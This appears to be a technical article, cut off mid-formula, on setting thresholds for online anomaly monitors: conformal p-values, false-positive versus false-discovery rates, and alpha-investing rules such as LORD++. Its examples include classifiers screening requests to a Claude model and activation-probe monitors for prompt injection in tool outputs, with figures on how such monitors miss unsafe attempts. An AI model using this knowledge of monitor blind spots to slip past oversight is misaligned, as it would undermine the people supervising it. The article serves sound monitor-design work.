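# Bounding the false-alarm rate of online anomaly monitors for deployed machine-learning systems

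## What the monitor does and what counts as a false alarm

An online anomaly monitor watches a stream of items, such as requests to a web service or readings from a sensor, and raises an alarm when one looks unlike normal data. Engineers use such monitors to catch fraud, break-ins, failing machines and misuse of AI systems. Most monitors use a machine-learning model, trained beforehand, to give each item a score, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and it determines how often the monitor alerts people for no reason. Statisticians have found several ways to choose it so that false alarms provably stay below a stated level. But these methods bound different quantities, and a monitor that satisfies one bound can badly violate another.

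For each item that arrives, the pre-trained model gives an anomaly score, where a higher score means the item is less like normal data. The monitor compares the score with a threshold and decides at once whether to raise an alarm. It cannot revise this decision when later items arrive, because an alarm will already have blocked the request or woken the engineer. Sometimes a person checks the item afterwards and confirms whether it was normal or anomalous, which is known as feedback. The threshold may stay fixed or change over time, but it can depend only on information the monitor has received so far.

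The AI company Anthropic runs such a loop in front of its language model Claude Fable 5. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every user request for restricted topics such as offensive cybersecurity. When a classifier fires, a less capable model usually answers instead, and users can report blocks they think were wrong. Email screening works similarly. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) scored messages for signs of phishing and, depending on how extreme the score was, sent suspicious ones to an analyst or a specialist, or blocked them automatically. In IT operations, the items are often measurements. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a computing service's resource use, where only unusually large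 values should trigger an alert.

A monitor can rank cases well and still lack a usable threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether it would carry out an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. One monitor scored a random unsafe attempt higher than a random safe one about 92% of the time. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance, so the zero is a rough estimate. Two other monitors in the same test, with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

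### Normal items, p-values and error rates

A normal item is one drawn from the reference distribution, the source of ordinary data that the monitor should not flag. An alarm on a normal item is false. This statistical definition may not match what the person affected by an alarm would call false. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive is a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. Virology and toxicology are within that scope because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. If an honest virologist's question triggers the classifier, the alarm is therefore correct by the company's definition, even though the virologist would call it false. Whoever builds a monitor has to decide what counts as normal before applying the bounds, because they cover only items from the reference distribution.

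In statistical terms, the monitor tests a null hypothesis for each item: "this item is normal". Raising an alarm means rejecting that hypothesis. The evidence takes the form of a p-value, a number p between 0 and 1 with the property that, for a normal item,

P(p ≤ u) ≤ u for every u between 0 and 1.

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.01 therefore flags a normal item with probability at most 1%. The p-value describes how rarely normal items look this extreme. It is not the probability that the item is normal, which also depends on how common anomalies are.

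A p-value can come from a forecast of the next reading, if the forecast is good. Conformal p-values apply more widely. They come from ranking the new item's score among the scores of a calibration set of known normal items. This ranking assumes that the items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck, although the cards are not independent. Hourly temperatures are not exchangeable, because each reading resembles the one before it. For a monitor, exchangeability means that a new item, if normal, differs from the calibration items only by chance.

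Four quantities describe how a monitor performs. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal items that trigger an alarm. Power is the share of real anomalies that trigger one; engineers also call it recall, detection rate or true-positive rate. The other two start from the alarms. Let R be the number of alarms up to some time and V the number of those that are false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is

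FDP = V / max(R, 1),

which is the share of alarms that are false, with the value zero when there are no alarms. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP, averaged over the randomness in the data. When there are alarms, 1 − FDP is what machine-learning researchers call precision.

### Why a low false-positive rate can leave most alarms false

Take a monitor that reads 10,000 items a day, of which 10 are anomalous. Suppose its threshold gives an FPR of 1% and a power of 80%. Of the 9,990 normal items about 100 trigger an alarm, and of the 10 anomalies 8 do. About 93% of the alarms are false. A stricter threshold might bring the FPR down to 0.1% at the price of lowering power to 60%. That leaves about 10 false alarms and 6 true ones, so about 62% of alarms are still false. (These percentages are ratios of expected counts. With this many alarms a day, the FDR is close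 to them.)

The general formula makes the dependence plain. If a share π of the items is anomalous, the false share of alarms is roughly

(1 − π) × FPR / [(1 − π) × FPR + π × power].

A fixed threshold on a valid p-value bounds the FPR however many anomalies occur, because the FPR depends on how normal items score. The false share of alarms also depends on π and on power, and the threshold determines neither. The table shows results for the same monitor with different numbers of anomalies, and includes the stricter threshold for comparison.

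| Anomalies among 10,000 items | FPR | Power | False alarms | True alarms | False share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 80% | 100 | 8 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 6 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 90 | 800 | 10% |

With the FPR fixed at 1%, the false share ranges from 10% to 100%. Real streams tend to be near the high end because anomalies typically make up less than 1% of items, as Rebjock and colleagues note. To get the false share down to 10% with 10 anomalies a day and 60% power, the monitor could raise only two false alarms every three days, an FPR of about 1 in 15,000. A threshold that strict would probably reduce power below 60%, which would push the required FPR lower still. The threshold would also be right only while anomalies kept arriving at the same rate.

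Security researchers call this mistake the base-rate fallacy, after a paper on intrusion detection that Stefan Axelsson published in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts would be needed to handle the false alarms. A network that takes in 2.5 terabytes a day receives about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them produces some 443,000 false alarms an hour, and if an analyst can clear twelve an hour, the site needs about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher acknowledges that counting packets makes the problem look worse than counting sessions would, but no plausible change of unit would reduce the number of analysts to a practical level.

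### Which bound an operator might want

An FPR bound protects the people and processes behind the normal items. If each alarm blocks a customer, the operator cares how often an innocent customer gets blocked, regardless of how many attackers are in the stream. False alarms can also lose the operator business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. An FPR bound also makes workload predictable. Bista and colleagues consider a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. About 500 legitimate emails a day go to review at an FPR of 1%, and about 750 at 1.5%.

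An FDR bound protects the people who act on alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the FDR as, roughly, wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort. The paper also warns of alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system that repeatedly raises false alarms. An analyst who finds that 93 of every 100 alarms are false has good reason to check the next one less carefully.

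Some operators knowingly accept that a large share of their alarms will be false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on detecting malicious commands, recommends tolerating extra false positives and having analysts review them, because a model that flags fewer commands risks missing real attacks. Anthropic made a similar choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

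Published figures often measure neither the FPR nor the FDR. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a screening system for Claude flagged 0.05% of all queries, harmful and harmless together, during a month of real traffic. If nearly all queries are harmless, the FPR over that month cannot have been much above 0.05%. The FDR could have been anything, because the figure does not show how many of the flags were correct.

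### What to ask of a guarantee

Anyone who claims that a monitor is calibrated should be able to say which error the bound limits, what it averages over, which sequences of items it holds for, and what feedback it needs.

Erbacher found intrusion-detection papers that use "false alarm rate" to mean the FPR, the FDR, the share of attacks missed, or the average or sum of the FPR and the share missed. One paper compared detectors using figures calculated with different formulas. The first monitor in the example above would have a "false alarm rate" of 1%, 93% or 20%, depending on the definition.

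Because the FDR is an average, an FDR of 10% is compatible with nine days without a false alarm and a tenth on which every alarm is false. An operator who cannot tolerate such a day needs a bound on the false discovery exceedance, the probability that the FDP exceeds a set limit. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) addresses this problem. The FDR also depends on how days without alarms are counted. If a stream has no anomalies and the monitor raises an alarm on one day in twenty, every alarm is false, yet the daily FDR is only 5% because the nineteen days without alarms count as zero.

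An FPR likewise averages over a particular mix of normal items. For an earlier version of Anthropic's screening system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of much harder questions. If such hard questions made up 1% of normal traffic, they would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the overall FPR, but the chemists asking them would be blocked about one time in four.

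Counting false alarms per task instead of per step can change the rate just as much. Gao points out that false alarms affect an operator task by task, and a monitor may have many chances to fire during one task. If each of ten independent steps has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Methods that raise alarms about whole runs account for this accumulation directly.

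For sequences, the conformal guarantee requires a new normal item to be exchangeable with the calibration set. Many rules for bounding the false discovery rate also require each normal item's p-value to be independent of all other p-values, an assumption that Rebjock and colleagues call questionable for some time series. A proof that relies on either assumption gives little assurance if the stream has daily cycles or its normal traffic changes after launch.

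Leong (2026) observes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that true labels typically do not arrive in real time in production safety systems. The labels that do arrive are often one-sided. Users of Fable 5 can report a wrong block, but an attacker whose request was wrongly allowed has no reason to report it, so this feedback can correct false alarms but does not reveal misses.

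None of these false-alarm bounds limits missed anomalies. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies them all, because its FPR and FDR are both zero. Bista and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee recall, and their results show how much recall can drop. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to rate how suspicious each email was. It returned only ten distinct scores, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. An ordinary threshold set for a 1% FPR produced an FPR of 1.5% and caught 88.7% of the phishing and spam. The conformal threshold kept the FPR to 0.1% but caught 56.4%. Averaging three randomised ratings per email gave a finer scale, and the conformal threshold then caught 73.2% at an FPR of 0.5%.

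## Turning a pre-trained score into a p-value

An anomaly score has no fixed scale. A score of 3.1 may be routine for one model and extreme for another, so the number alone does not tell an operator how often normal items reach it. The conformal method finds out by comparison. The operator sets aside a calibration set of n normal items, scores them and stores the results. When a new item arrives with score s, the monitor computes

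p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is no larger than a chosen threshold α.

The same rule is equivalent to a cutoff on the raw score. Let ℓ be α(n + 1), rounded down. Then p is at most α exactly when the new item scores above the ℓ-th highest calibration score. With 999 calibration items and α = 0.01, ℓ is 10, so the monitor only has to store the tenth-highest calibration score and flag any item that scores above it.

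Suppose nine calibration items have scores of 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4, 2.9, 3.5 and 5.2. If a new item scores 3.1, two calibration scores are at least that high, so p = (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. An item that scores 6.0 is above all nine and gets p = 0.1, the smallest value possible with nine calibration items. If the operator sets α = 0.25, the monitor flags items with p = 0.1 or 0.2. The false-positive rate is then 20% rather than 25%, because p is always a multiple of 0.1.

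### Why normal items rarely get small p-values

Suppose the new item is normal, and therefore exchangeable with the calibration items. Pool all n + 1 scores and sort them from highest to lowest, assuming for now that no two are equal. Exchangeability makes the new item equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Its p-value is its place divided by n + 1. The number of places that give a p-value of at most u is u(n + 1), rounded down, and therefore

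P(p ≤ u) = ⌊u(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ u.

The argument is slightly different when scores can tie. Each item in the pool has its own p-value, the share of the pool that scores at least as high as it does. Consider the lowest-scoring item whose p-value is at most u. By definition, at most u(n + 1) items in the pool score at least as high as it does. These include every item whose p-value is at most u, so there are at most u(n + 1) such items. The new item is equally likely to be any member of the pool, so its p-value is at most u with probability at most u.

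Ties therefore leave the guarantee intact, but they raise p-values and make the monitor more cautious than the operator asked for, as happened in the email test with only ten distinct scores. One remedy is to break ties at random. *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman) multiplies the number of tied items, including the new one, by a random number τ between 0 and 1. In the nine-item case, a new score of 3.5 ties with one calibration score. The ordinary p-value is 0.3, and the randomised one is (1 + 2τ)/10, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses the same method when there are no ties, which makes the p-value of a normal item exactly uniform between 0 and 1. But two identical items can then get different decisions, which is hard to justify to a customer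 whose request the monitor blocked.

The proof places only two requirements on the scoring function: it must be fixed before it is applied to the calibration items, and the monitor must apply the same function to the new item. The proof does not use the training data. As Vovk (2025) points out for independent data in *Inductive randomness predictors*, only the calibration and test items need to come from the same source. An operator can therefore use a vendor's model that was trained on data from a different source, as long as none of the calibration items were in the training data.

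Calibrating on the training data does break the guarantee. A model usually fits the items it learned from better than new ones, so a normal new item tends to look stranger than the items it is ranked against. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*, compared a conformal detector with two earlier methods that rank new sequences against the training data. On server logs, both earlier methods had false-positive rates far above the levels they aimed for, while the conformal detector stayed within its target on average. (On earthquake data the earlier methods also kept to their targets, so the damage varies.)

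### What a poor score costs

The proof doesn't assume that the score is any good, so it also holds for a useless one. If a model ignores its input and returns a random number, its conformal p-values are still valid, but a threshold of 1% flags 1% of anomalies as well as 1% of normal items.

Power depends on how many anomalies outscore the ℓ-th highest calibration item. Only the top end of the normal scores matters, so a monitor can rank items well overall and still have low power. Suppose 8% of normal items outscore every anomaly and the other 92% score below every anomaly. A randomly chosen anomaly then outscores a randomly chosen normal item 92% of the time, about as often as for the best-ranking monitor in Gao's test. But a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate falls within that top 8%, above every anomaly, so the monitor detects none of them.

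Valid detectors can have very different detection rates, as Zhang and colleagues' earthquake data show. All three methods kept to a target false-positive rate of 5%, but they detected 6.5%, 69.2% and 98.4% of one set of anomalous sequences. The differences came largely from which kinds of anomaly affect each score. One of the weak scores, for example, barely changes when events are spaced too evenly.

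Even the direction of a score can be wrong. One score that Zhang and colleagues designed was *lower* for some anomalies than for normal sequences, so the ordinary one-sided p-value rated those anomalies as more normal than the normal data. They fixed this with a two-sided p-value, which doubles the smaller of the two one-sided values, and then doubled again to combine two such scores. The result is still a valid p-value, but its smallest possible value is four times as large, which can matter a good deal when there are few calibration items.

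### What the "+1" does

The "+1" keeps the p-value above zero. Without it, the p-value would be the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. An item that outscores the whole calibration set would then get p = 0, and the monitor would flag it at any threshold. If scores are continuous, a normal item does this with probability exactly 1/(n + 1), and ties can only make it rarer. With 99 calibration items, that is 1% of normal traffic. In the stream of 10,000 items a day from the previous section, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms a day even with a threshold of one in a million.

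The omission matters more at lower thresholds. With 1,000 calibration items and α = 0.01, the average false-positive rate without the correction is 11/1,001, or about 1.1%, a difference few people would notice. At α = 0.001 it is about 0.2%, twice the stated level. At α = 0.0001 it is about 0.1%, ten times the stated level. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the new item as part of its own comparison group, as the proof does, and removes the error.

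With n calibration items, no p-value can fall below 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of α requires at least 1/α − 1 items: 999 for a threshold of 0.001, and 14,999 for the false-positive rate of 1 in 15,000 needed in the earlier example. With fewer items, the monitor never raises an alarm on any input, and an operator watching only the false-alarm count would see no sign of the problem.

Some methods can produce p-values below the floor, but each has a drawback. A randomised p-value can be arbitrarily small, but its size depends partly on a random number. With 999 calibration items and a threshold of 0.0001, an item that scores higher than the entire calibration set has only a one-in-ten chance of being flagged. Another method fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and takes the p-value from its tail. Hennhöfer and colleagues offer this in their software and state that it has no finite-sample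 guarantee. The curve has to extrapolate beyond the highest calibration score, where there are no data to check it.

Vovk found a small improvement that keeps a proof. Choose a cutoff a before seeing the calibration scores. If the new item scores above a and every calibration item scores below it, report

nⁿ / (n + 1)ⁿ⁺¹ ≈ 0.37/n

and otherwise report the ordinary conformal p-value. To see why this is valid, let q be the probability that a normal item exceeds a. With independent items, the chance that the new one exceeds a and none of the n others do is q(1 − q)ⁿ. That is largest when q = 1/(n + 1), where it equals the reported value. So with 999 calibration items the smallest p-value drops from 0.001 to about 0.00037. In the language of statistical decision theory, conformal p-values are "inadmissible", because this rule never gives a larger p-value and sometimes gives a smaller one. But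 the gain is at most a factor of about 2.7, it requires independence rather than exchangeability, and it appears only if the cutoff lands in the right place. Vovk leaves open whether any such improvement is clearly more useful. For most monitors, collecting three times as many normal items is probably the simpler route.

### The guarantee for one particular calibration set

The validity proof averages over both the new item and the calibration set. If a thousand operators each drew their own calibration set, their false-positive rates would average at most α. But a single operator typically draws one set and uses it for months. The cutoff is then fixed, and the false-positive rate is the chance that a normal item's score exceeds it. This rate may be above or below α, and processing more items does not bring it closer to α.

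If the normal items are independent and their scores continuous, we can calculate exactly how much the false-positive rate varies. Exchangeability alone is not enough. For each of the n calibration scores, the probability that a new normal item would score higher is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and these n probabilities are independent. The cutoff is the ℓ-th highest score, so the false-positive rate is the ℓ-th smallest of these probabilities, which follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) takes this result from earlier work by Vovk and builds its own correction on it.

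With 999 calibration items and α = 0.01, the distribution is Beta(10, 990), which has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger calibration sets.

| Calibration items | Mean FPR | Standard deviation | FPR that one set in 20 exceeds | Chance that FPR exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 0.99 points | 3.0% | 22% |
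| 999 | 1% | 0.31 points | 1.6% | 7% |
| 9,999 | 1% | 0.10 points | 1.2% | under 0.01% |

An operator with an unlucky set of 999 calibration items might therefore see 160 false alarms every day instead of 100, even from a correctly calibrated monitor. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate is roughly 1/√ℓ times the target rate, so keeping it within a tenth of the target requires ℓ to be about 100. That takes 10,000 calibration items for a 1% threshold and 100,000 for a 0.1% threshold. The minimum of 999 items for a 0.1% threshold looks inadequate by this measure, because it gives ℓ = 1, and about one calibration set in seven then produces more than double the intended rate.

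The average is also taken over different kinds of normal item, so a monitor can block some people, like the chemists in the previous section, far more often than α suggests. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a remedy for when the monitor can tell an item's category before deciding. The monitor ranks the item only against calibration items from the same category, and the bound then holds for each category separately. However, each category needs a large enough calibration set of its own. Vovk also proves that a method guaranteeing the bound for each individual item would be useless.

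### Correcting for an unlucky calibration set

An operator who wants a bound for the calibration set actually in use has to accept some chance δ that the set is too unrepresentative for the bound to hold. If the threshold stays fixed, the calculation is short. Call E the false-positive rate to guarantee. The true rate exceeds E exactly when fewer than ℓ calibration items land in the top E share of normal scores. So, following Vovk, the operator chooses ℓ small enough that

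P(Binomial(n, E) ≤ ℓ − 1) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 calibration items, E = 1% and δ = 10%, the largest ℓ that works is 6, so the monitor should flag items with p up to about 0.006 rather than 0.01. This formula is more useful than the simpler one in the same paper, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the nominal rate. Here that term is 3.4 percentage points, so the simpler formula could never certify a rate of 1%.

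Rules that limit the false discovery rate change the threshold as the stream goes on, and an operator may want to choose the threshold after looking at the scores. Bates and colleagues therefore correct the p-value so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, it is valid at every threshold at once.

Their method replaces each possible p-value i/(n + 1) with a larger number bᵢ. An item gets a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less if it outscores the i-th highest calibration item. For a normal item, the true probability of doing so is the i-th smallest of n uniform numbers, as above. If bᵢ is at least that large, then reporting bᵢ does not overstate the evidence. So all that is needed is a list b₁, …, bₙ that lies above the n sorted uniform numbers, all of them together, with probability at least 1 − δ. One such list comes from a generalised form of Simes' inequality, a standard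 tool in multiple testing:

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × ∏ (n + 1 − i − j)/(n − j)]^(1/k), with the product over j = 0, …, k − 1.

Bates and colleagues recommend k = n/2, which keeps the smallest p-values small and increases the large ones, which never trigger alarms. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible one rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. To be flagged at 0.01, an item needs an uncorrected p-value of about 0.004 or less, compared with 0.006 for the fixed-threshold calculation, because this correction allows the threshold to move. Getting a corrected p-value down to 0.001 takes about 4,600 calibration items, compared with 999 without the correction.

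The paper also gives a version that combines the Simes list with one from large-sample theory and uses simulation to check that the result holds for the n at hand. It tests this version on seven benchmark data sets with an isolation forest, a common detector that looks for items that a few random cuts of the data can separate from the rest. Decisions are made in batches with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table shows the average power and the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across splits of the data.

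| Data set | Power, ordinary | Power, corrected | FDR exceeded by one split in ten, ordinary | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
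| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

With default settings, the same kind of detector caught nearly all the anomalies in one data set and none in another, although the average false discovery rate never went meaningfully above 20% in any data set. The correction that gives the stronger guarantee worked as intended, but the share of detections it removed varied widely. It removed almost none when the score separated anomalies clearly, as on Shuttle, but more than three quarters on Digits.

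Understandably, people skip this correction. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for their detector but leave the correction out of their experiments, because their data sets were small and it would have made detection too conservative. That is defensible for a benchmark, but for a monitor that will run on one calibration set for a year, collecting the extra normal items seems worthwhile. With either version of the p-value, any chance peculiarities of the calibration set affect all the p-values computed from it.

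### Where the method comes from, and software for it

Conformal methods began as a way to attach reliable error rates to predictions. Vovk's 2012 paper traces them to two papers from 1999, one by Vovk and colleagues and one by Saunders and colleagues. The original method computes a p-value for each possible label of a new item and keeps the labels whose p-value is above the threshold. It can be slow because it may have to refit the model for each label. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed the "inductive" version, which trains the model once and calibrates on held-out items. The formula at the start of this section is the inductive version without labels.

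Laxhammar and Falkman brought the idea to anomaly detection, with a focus on ships and other moving objects. *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011) proposed a detector with a "well-calibrated false alarm rate", and they published an inductive one in 2015. The 2011 detector compares each new item with a growing collection of everything seen so far. If the items are independent and normal, the false-alarm rate settles near α over time, because the luck of the first few items fades as the collection grows. To keep anomalies out of the collection, they suggest that a person check each alarm and that the detector add every item except the confirmed anomalies, but anomalies that raise no alarm still get in.

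The Python package nonconform, published by Hennhöfer and colleagues in 2026, wraps detectors from scikit-learn and PyOD, or custom ones, and returns conformal p-values. An operator whose model is already running can skip training and call `calibrate` on a held-out set of normal items. In the paper's demonstration on the Shuttle data, an isolation forest with 1,000 calibration items had a false discovery rate of 18%, against a target of 20%, and 99% power.

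By default, the package gives the average guarantee. The calibration-conditional guarantee requires one extra argument and a choice of δ. The package also by default rejects some popular PyOD detectors, such as ECOD and COPOD, because they recompute their scores from whatever batch they receive. These detectors have no fixed scoring function, so the rank argument does not apply to them.

The package's Python Package Index (PyPI) page, *Conformal Anomaly Detection*, states that calibration cannot fix an unsuitable detector or a mismatched calibration set, and that data with patterns over time or space need separate treatment first. It also says the package is designed mainly for single batches of data. In a stream, the p-values arrive one at a time, and users need an optional add-on to decide how small each one must be to control the false discovery rate.

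## Setting the alarm threshold so that few alarms are false

With a fixed threshold, the share of alarms that are false depends on how common anomalies are. To bound the false discovery rate (FDR), a monitor has to loosen its threshold when alarms are frequent and tighten it when they are rare.

### Why the standard correction needs the whole batch

Statisticians usually control the FDR with a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It sorts N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most αi/N, where α is the target FDR. It then flags the items with the i smallest p-values. With five items and α = 0.1, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.02, the next with 0.04, and so on, up to the largest with 0.1.

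Suppose the first of the five items has p = 0.03. If the other four have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.6 and 0.8, then 0.03 is the third smallest and lies below its limit of 0.06, so the procedure flags the first item and two others. If the other four instead have p-values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, it flags nothing, so the decision about the first item depends on items that have not yet arrived. An operator could collect items into batches and run the procedure on each batch, but every alarm would then have to wait until its batch was full.

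The simplest rule that works one item at a time is alpha-spending. The operator chooses p-value thresholds in advance so that they add up to at most α over the whole life of the monitor. The expected number of false alarms is then at most α, and so is the chance of even one. This guarantee is much stricter than an FDR bound and leaves very little power. A monitor that processes 10,000 items a day processes 3.65 million in a year. If the operator divides α = 0.1 equally among them, an item needs a p-value below 1 in 36.5 million to raise an alarm.

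### A budget that alarms replenish

Foster and Stine proposed a more generous scheme in 2008, called alpha-investing. The monitor again has a limited budget, its alpha-wealth, but each alarm adds to it. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, set out the accounts. Before each item, the monitor chooses a threshold α_t. If the item raises no alarm, the wealth falls by α_t/(1 − α_t). If it raises one, the wealth goes up by a reward of at most α. The wealth must never become negative. (The cost is slightly more than α_t because only items that raise no alarm incur it. For a normal item with an exact p-value, the expected cost is α_t.)

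With α = 0.1, testing an item at a threshold of 0.01 reduces the error budget by about 0.0101 if the item raises no alarm, so the 0.1 added by one alarm is enough for almost ten such tests. Ten normal items tested at this threshold produce 0.1 false alarms on average, so each alarm allows about a tenth of a false alarm, which is the proportion the operator asked for.

Aharoni and Rosset generalised the scheme by letting the operator choose the threshold α_t, the cost φ_t and the reward ψ_t separately. The wealth changes according to

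W(t) = W(t − 1) − φ_t + R_t ψ_t,

where R_t is 1 if item t raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. The reward can be at most the smaller of φ_t + b and φ_t/α_t + b − 1, for a constant b. An operator who accepts a stricter threshold at the same cost can therefore earn more from an alarm, up to a limit.

The best-known rule of this kind is LORD ("levels based on recent discovery"), which Javanmard and Montanari (2015) introduced in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*. In its later versions, each test reduces the wealth by its threshold, and each alarm adds a fixed reward. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) proved that two of these versions bound the FDR for independent p-values, provided that the starting wealth and one reward total at most α. With α = 0.1 and a starting wealth of 0.05, for example, the reward could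 be at most 0.05.

*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) showed that only the first alarm needs this smaller reward. All later alarms can earn the full α, and the FDR bound still holds. The resulting rule, LORD++, sets the threshold for item t to

α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) γ_{t−τ₁} + α (γ_{t−τ₂} + γ_{t−τ₃} + …).

Here W₀ is the starting wealth, τ_k is the time of the k-th alarm, and the formula includes only alarms before time t. The numbers γ₁, γ₂, … never increase and sum to at most 1. They determine how LORD++ spreads the starting wealth, and then each reward, over the items that follow, with the largest portion going to the next item. The rule needs no feedback, because a false alarm adds the same reward as a true one.

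### Why the bound holds

Ramdas and colleagues also give a simpler way to understand LORD++, which doesn't mention wealth. Let R(t) be the number of alarms up to time t. A monitor only has to choose its thresholds so that, at every time t,

(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t) / max(R(t), 1) ≤ α.

The left side is a conservative estimate of the false share of alarms. A normal item triggers an alarm with probability at most α_t, so the sum of the normal items' thresholds is at least the expected number of false alarms. It isn't known which items are normal, so the monitor adds up the thresholds of all items, which can only make the estimate larger.

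LORD++ meets this condition. Before the first alarm, its thresholds add up to at most W₀. The first alarm raises that limit to α, and each later alarm raises it by another α. The first increase is smaller because the denominator, max(R(t), 1), stays at 1 when the first alarm occurs.

To turn the estimate into a bound, the p-values have to be conditionally valid. For a normal item, this means that

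P(p_t ≤ α_t | all earlier decisions) ≤ α_t.

Ordinary validity is not enough here, because the threshold depends on earlier alarms. If a p-value tended to be small just when the threshold was high, normal items could trigger too many alarms even though each p-value was valid on its own. Let V(T) be the number of false alarms up to time T. Then

E[V(T)] ≤ E[sum of α_t over normal items] ≤ E[sum of α_t over all items] ≤ α E[max(R(T), 1)].

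The first step uses conditional validity, the second adds the thresholds of the anomalies, and the third uses the condition on the running estimate. Dividing by E[max(R(T), 1)] bounds the marginal FDR (mFDR), the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, where zero alarms count as one.

The mFDR and the FDR can differ widely. Suppose that on half of all days a monitor raises 100 alarms, of which 2 are false, and on the other half it raises a single alarm, which is false. The mFDR for a day is 1.5/50.5, or about 3%. The FDR is the average of 2% and 100%, or 51%. The mFDR describes the workload of a team that handles the alarms from many days together. But someone who wants to know what share of a single day's alarms to expect to be false needs the FDR.

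Bounding the FDR is harder because each false alarm counts as 1/R(T), and R(T) includes later alarms. To handle this, Ramdas and colleagues imagine rerunning the monitor on the same stream with the p-value of one normal item t replaced by 0, so that t is certain to raise an alarm. R′ is the number of alarms in this rerun. If t had already raised an alarm in the original run, the alarms stay the same and R′ equals R(T).

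R′ does not depend on the item's actual p-value. If that p-value is also independent of all the others, the item raises an alarm with probability at most α_t whatever the value of R′, so it adds at most E[α_t/R′] to the FDR. The proof also requires monotone thresholds, meaning that an extra alarm never lowers a later threshold. Forcing an alarm at time t then cannot remove any later ones, so R′ is at least max(R(T), 1), and the item adds at most E[α_t/max(R(T), 1)]. Summing over the normal items and using the condition on the running estimate gives an FDR of at most α.

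If thresholds were not monotone, a false alarm could suppress later alarms. False alarms would then tend to occur in streams with few alarms, where each one makes up a larger share of the total. The original alpha-investing rule has this problem because it sets each threshold to a fraction of the current wealth. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) explains that this is why the rule has been proven to control the mFDR but not the FDR. Independence is harder for a monitor to satisfy, since conformal p-values that share a calibration set are dependent.

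### What happens when no alarm comes

For LORD++, the 2017 paper suggests a starting wealth of α/2 and

γ_j = 0.0722 × log(max(j, 2)) / (j × exp(√log j)),

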